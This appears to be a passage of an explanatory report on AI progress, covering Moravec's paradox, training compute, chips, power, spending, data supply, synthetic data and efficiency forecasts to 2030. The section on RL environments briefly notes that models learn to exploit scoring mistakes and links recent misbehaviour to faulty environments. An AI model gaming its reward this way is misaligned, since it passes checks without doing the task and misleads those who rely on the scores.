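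Hans Moravec offered an older and broader explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are extremely sophisticated, and people find them easy only because the work happens unconsciously. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people have not had time to become good at it, and computers can match them more easily.

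Moravec's observation has a mixed record as a forecast. Networks learned to recognize faces and animals, an ancient human skill, long before they could prove theorems. They also learned early to read, a skill only a few thousand years old. Moravec was writing about handwritten programs, which required the programmer to know how a skill works. A network needs examples instead, so its success depends on whether those examples exist.

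But the evolutionary age of a skill may also affect how much people write about it. People write down what others need to learn, such as the names of car models or the proof of a theorem. Hardly anyone writes down how a flag looks when the wind blows towards the viewer, because everyone can already see it. If so, the text that models learn from rarely describes skills that evolution gave to everybody, and Moravec's explanation is partly about data.

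### Has the contrast reversed?

The choice of tests exaggerates the reversal. Reviewers selected the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense because people agree on the answers, so people were bound to score well. ImageNet, with its many dog breeds, had favoured the networks. The human baseline also differs, since models are now compared with specialists in mathematics but with any attentive adult in vision. Most adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath.

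The evidence on whether perception or reasoning is now harder for models also depends on the test conditions. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, small models that answered without written steps failed more often on reasoning questions. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, where large models could think at length, faulty logic caused only 5 percent of the failures. A plausible explanation is that written steps and reinforcement learning removed much of the difficulty with reasoning but left the difficulty with perception. If so, perception now holds models back more than reasoning does because reasoning improved, not because perception became harder or networks lost an ability.

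The sceptics of 2017 were right that neural networks do well where training examples are plentiful and new cases resemble them, but they were wrong to treat this as true of perception in general. It is true of naming objects in ordinary photographs, but not of recognising silhouettes, judging depth or working out why someone stopped running after a bus. Reasoning tasks also differ from one another, since in mathematics developers could generate practice problems and check the answers automatically. Dividing tasks by whether they have plentiful examples or automatic scoring fits the results since 2012 better than dividing them into perception and cognition.

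If this distinction is right, models should improve quickly at judging size and space once companies train them for it, because developers can measure depth with sensors or generate scenes by computer in which every distance is known. Models should improve more slowly on questions about what people intend, because only human judgment can supply the answers. If models still confused overlap with alignment after extensive training on scenes with known distances, the distinction would be wrong, and the case for a real limit on what these networks can learn to see would be much stronger.

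## 2026 onwards: how far compute, data and spending can grow

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2022, so these models used less than five times as much. If training compute had kept growing at its average rate since 2010, it would have increased about 340-fold over those four years. If the best models no longer need record amounts of training compute, limits on chips, power and money may matter less for reasoning than forecasters assumed.

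### What the models of 2026 take to train

Anthropic says that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the article's summary, McCandlish explains that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their figures. The compute total includes reinforcement learning (RL) as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models that their safety laws cover, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers.

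McCandlish did not say which models he meant. Replying to backslashN, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters on each token and trained on about 60 tokens for each of those parameters, or 27 trillion in all:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

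This guess fits the statement, but Nesov had previously guessed 650 billion parameters and lowered the number to make it fit, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish parameter counts, so guesses like this one are the best outsiders have.

OpenAI probably uses more compute. GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman calls it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. A chip of that generation can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the estimated total in about 110 days, so the estimate is plausible. But about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest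 leading ones, so another model may have used more.

### Sparse models

An ordinary transformer uses all its weights on every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, replaces the small network in a layer with many alternatives, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

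Most layers of DeepSeek's V3 have 256 such experts. Each token goes to 8 of them, and to one more that all tokens share. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and does one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary network of the same total size.

The memory needed does not shrink, because the next token may go to any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on eight H100 chips. The operator must therefore link together enough fast memory for all the parameters, even though the arithmetic depends only on those used for each token.

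According to Nesov, the usual server for older Nvidia chips links eight of them, with 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, while the newer NVL72 rack links 72 chips, with 14 to 20 terabytes. Nesov assumes that Opus 4 has eight times as many parameters in total as it uses on each token, which would give it about 3.6 trillion parameters and require 3.6 terabytes of memory. That is too much for one older server but fits easily in one new rack. This hardware change alone therefore raised the size of model that a company can run cheaply about tenfold, regardless of training budgets. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep the fairly small GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of these racks, in mid to late 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on them and released it in September 2026.

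We can estimate running costs from the same guess. With 450 billion parameters in use, a million tokens take 9 × 10^17 operations. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed would do that in about 40 minutes, which costs a little over a dollar if the chip rents for 2 dollars an hour. Anthropic charged 25 dollars for a million output tokens from Opus 4.6. The difference is not all profit, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for weights to load from memory, and some sit idle when demand is low.

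Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. These trends matter for reasoning because long chains of thought are affordable only if tokens are cheap.

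### Chips and power

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The chips used to train GPT-6 Astra match roughly 250,000 H100s, just over 1 percent of that total. A single training run could become much larger before the world ran out of chips, but it would have to take chips from other uses, including answering customers' questions.

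Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. OpenAI's own capacity has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates how long a company can outgrow the market like this. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's computing capacity and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

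Growth in chip production appears to have slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Electric power is a more local problem. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity, up from 1.5 percent in 2024. That is an average of 108 gigawatts. The world can generate this much, but a training run needs a large share of its power in a few places. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. One gas-fired plant planned for data centres in Pennsylvania will generate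 4.4 gigawatts, which MacKenzie notes is more than Scotland's peak winter demand.

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a little over 10 in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a site of more than a gigawatt usually takes one to three years to build. Meta's Hyperion will take four or five, though Elon Musk's xAI finished its first large data centre in 122 days. Longer projects slow growth even if they all succeed, because a company has to commit the money years before it knows whether the previous generation of models paid off.

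### Money

The final training run is a small part of what a leading company spends. At the efficiency of the European example described earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 57 million H100-hours and cost roughly 115 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That would pay for nearly 90 such runs. Most of the money goes to running models for customers and to research, including experiments, synthetic data and RL for future models.

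Spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending this year at nearly 700 billion dollars, which still did not meet demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that in June the five biggest cloud companies were on course to spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses bring in, starting in the third quarter. But it also includes an August study of Anthropic's plans, which found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading AI companies. These findings are compatible because investors may keep lending to companies whose revenue is growing fast.

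The leading companies cannot keep up this pace for long. Epoch AI calculates that if they use up the spare capacity and still want fourfold growth, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even as chips improve. If spending were 1 trillion dollars in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach 8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of the world's current output. That would be affordable only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

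### Forecasts for 2030 and the record so far

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing at their existing rates until 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that this is technically feasible. It gives two figures for the growth in training compute by 2030, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth. Comparing forecasts therefore requires checking which years each one covers.

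The total compute of the leading companies has kept up with these forecasts, but the largest training runs seem to have fallen behind. Until 2023, each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP in 2025 to continue the pattern. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because RL was then a cheaper way to improve a model. Epoch AI correctly expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, but even GPT-6 Astra, a year after GPT-5, is estimated to have used slightly less than 10^27 FLOP.

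GPT-4.5, trained two years after GPT-4, may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. Training compute therefore grew nearly fourfold a year between those models, but only about twofold a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Three uncertain estimates are weak evidence of a trend, and companies may be training larger models in secret. Still, developers had the chips for larger runs and used them for something else.

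### The stock of human text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

The first of those years has arrived, and a sparse model pretrained with 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 60 tokens per active parameter would take about 97 trillion tokens, or a third of the estimated stock. An ordinary network trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter would take only 56 trillion, so sparse models save compute partly by using more data. When network size and data grow in proportion, the tokens needed grow as the square root of the compute.

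On this estimate, there is enough text for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra, but not for one ten times larger at 60 tokens per parameter. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a LessWrong commenter is more pessimistic and thinks the supply of text is plausibly something of a problem even at the compute available in 2026, and probably a serious one by 2028 to 2030. The commenter also points out that a shortage would not make the scaling laws false, since it would only mean that developers didn't have enough of one of the inputs.

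### Synthetic data and practice tasks

Developers can also generate training data with programs or with other models. For reasoning, the clearest success is AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. A program drew random diagrams, deduced everything that followed from them and traced each conclusion back to the steps it needed. The researchers used the resulting set of about 100 million theorems and proofs to train a language model from scratch, without human proofs. Together with the program's deduction rules, the model solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 10 for the best earlier method.

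It worked because the deduction rules guaranteed that every example was correct, but a language model's output has no such guarantee. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models trains on text written by the previous one, rare facts and phrasings disappear first, and eventually the text turns into nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline stops if developers keep the human text and add the machine-written text to it. Companies do something closer to this, although the web now contains machine-written text that they did not choose. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher interviewed by MacKenzie, found that a model of Maltese gets worse if it trains on all the Maltese text online, because so much of it is bad machine translation.

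Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, shows that a model can learn to reason from carefully chosen synthetic text but needs another source for facts. About 40 percent of its training tokens were synthetic, many of them written by GPT-4o. With only 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 beat GPT-4o in Microsoft's tests on competition mathematics (80 to 75 percent) and on graduate-level science questions (56 to 51 percent). On short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3 percent and GPT-4o scored 39 percent.

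For the leading companies, tasks for RL are probably the more important substitute. An RL environment consists of a task, the tools needed for it and a way to score the result, for example a broken program with tests that a repaired version must pass. The model writes its own training text by attempting the task, so developers make up for a shortage of text with more compute and more work on designing tasks. Anthropic's figures suggest that this can work well. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, but their scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months. Later training, of which RL is a large part, must have produced nearly all of that gain.

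Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, and mistakes in their scoring are harmful because the model learns to exploit them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan linked some recent misbehaviour by models to faulty environments. So the supply of good tasks is limited by how much checking people, programs or other models can do.

### The same result for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a better method needs for the same result. If a model in 2025 took 9 units of compute to reach some score and a model in 2026 takes 3, efficiency has tripled. The estimates differ a good deal:

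| Estimate | Time to halve the compute needed | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, language models to 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Other estimates collected in 2026 | 6 to 8 months | 2.8-fold to 4-fold |
| Patel and Han, small models to 2025 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5 to 12 months | 2-fold to 6-fold |

These numbers may be too low for 2026. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a researcher behind one analysis of the subject stresses that the analysis and Epoch AI's paper both stop in 2023, so they leave out RL and several recent improvements to network design and training. Nesov guesses that new methods made pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI about three times as efficient in 2026, on top of earlier gains.

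Anthropic's Kaplan thinks efficiency has improved so much that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of that size in 2030 would match one of about 8 × 10^27 FLOP today, nearly nine times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim, but it is consistent with GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

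### Four years of growth

Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra and assumes that efficiency triples every year until late 2030. It also assumes that compute costs $2 per H100-hour now and that a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year, the historical rate that Epoch AI gives for AI chips.

| Growth in training compute | Compute after four years | Efficiency after four years | Combined gain | Cost of the run (billion dollars) | Text needed (trillion tokens) |
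|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold a year, the average since 2010 | 342 times | 81 times | 28,000 times | 130 | 1,800 |
| 2-fold a year, roughly the recent rate | 16 times | 81 times | 1,300 times | 6 | 390 |
| None | 1 | 81 times | 81 times | 0.4 | 97 |

The run in the top row looks out of reach because it would cost 130 billion dollars and need six times the estimated stock of text. The run in the middle row would cost about as much as developers already plan to spend, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that next-generation models will cost 1 to 10 billion dollars. It would need a little more text than the central estimate of the stock, and synthetic data could supply the difference.

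These two rows differ less in pretraining loss than in compute. Under the refitted scaling law, multiplying compute by 50 halves the part of the loss that scale can remove. A 28,000-fold increase would leave about 16 percent of that part, a 1,300-fold increase 28 percent, and an 81-fold increase 46 percent.

The weakest assumption is that efficiency keeps tripling every year. If it grew only 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiments, the combined gain in the middle row would be about 210 times instead of 1,300. Multiplying the two columns also treats them as independent, but researchers need compute to discover and test better methods, so the combined gain in the bottom row is probably too high. The table covers only pretraining. RL and longer chains of thought would add to these gains, and they have mattered at least as much for reasoning.

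### What will slow growth first

Money seems likely to be the first limit on growth, some time between 2027 and 2030. More spending can produce more chips and power plants after a delay, and text has partial substitutes, but nothing can replace the trillions of dollars that fourfold growth would soon require. Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies would keep adding chips even on a constant budget, and chips and training methods would keep improving.

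The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a harsher slowdown. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that repeating the scaling of the roughly six years from ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years, with no new stock of human text to draw on. Its reasoning about compute resembles Epoch AI's, but it predicts smaller gains from better methods. Epoch AI also lists causes unrelated to supply, such as a loss of confidence among investors or strict regulation. Companies may also choose to slow down. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

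AI's part in research could push the other way. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as valuable as before and that the code is no more verbose, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result. Spending is rising fast in any case. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, according to Epoch AI.

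If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, or about 6,600-fold in four years. That is five times the combined gain in the middle row of the table, even with no growth in training compute. McCandlish expects something like this, with progress speeding up even if training runs grow little.

However, research also needs experiments, and adding more AI researchers does not make a month-long experiment finish sooner. Kaplan plays down the size of single runs but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the probability that progress would speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among forecasters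 with a strong general record. Both groups answered before AI began proving famous theorems.
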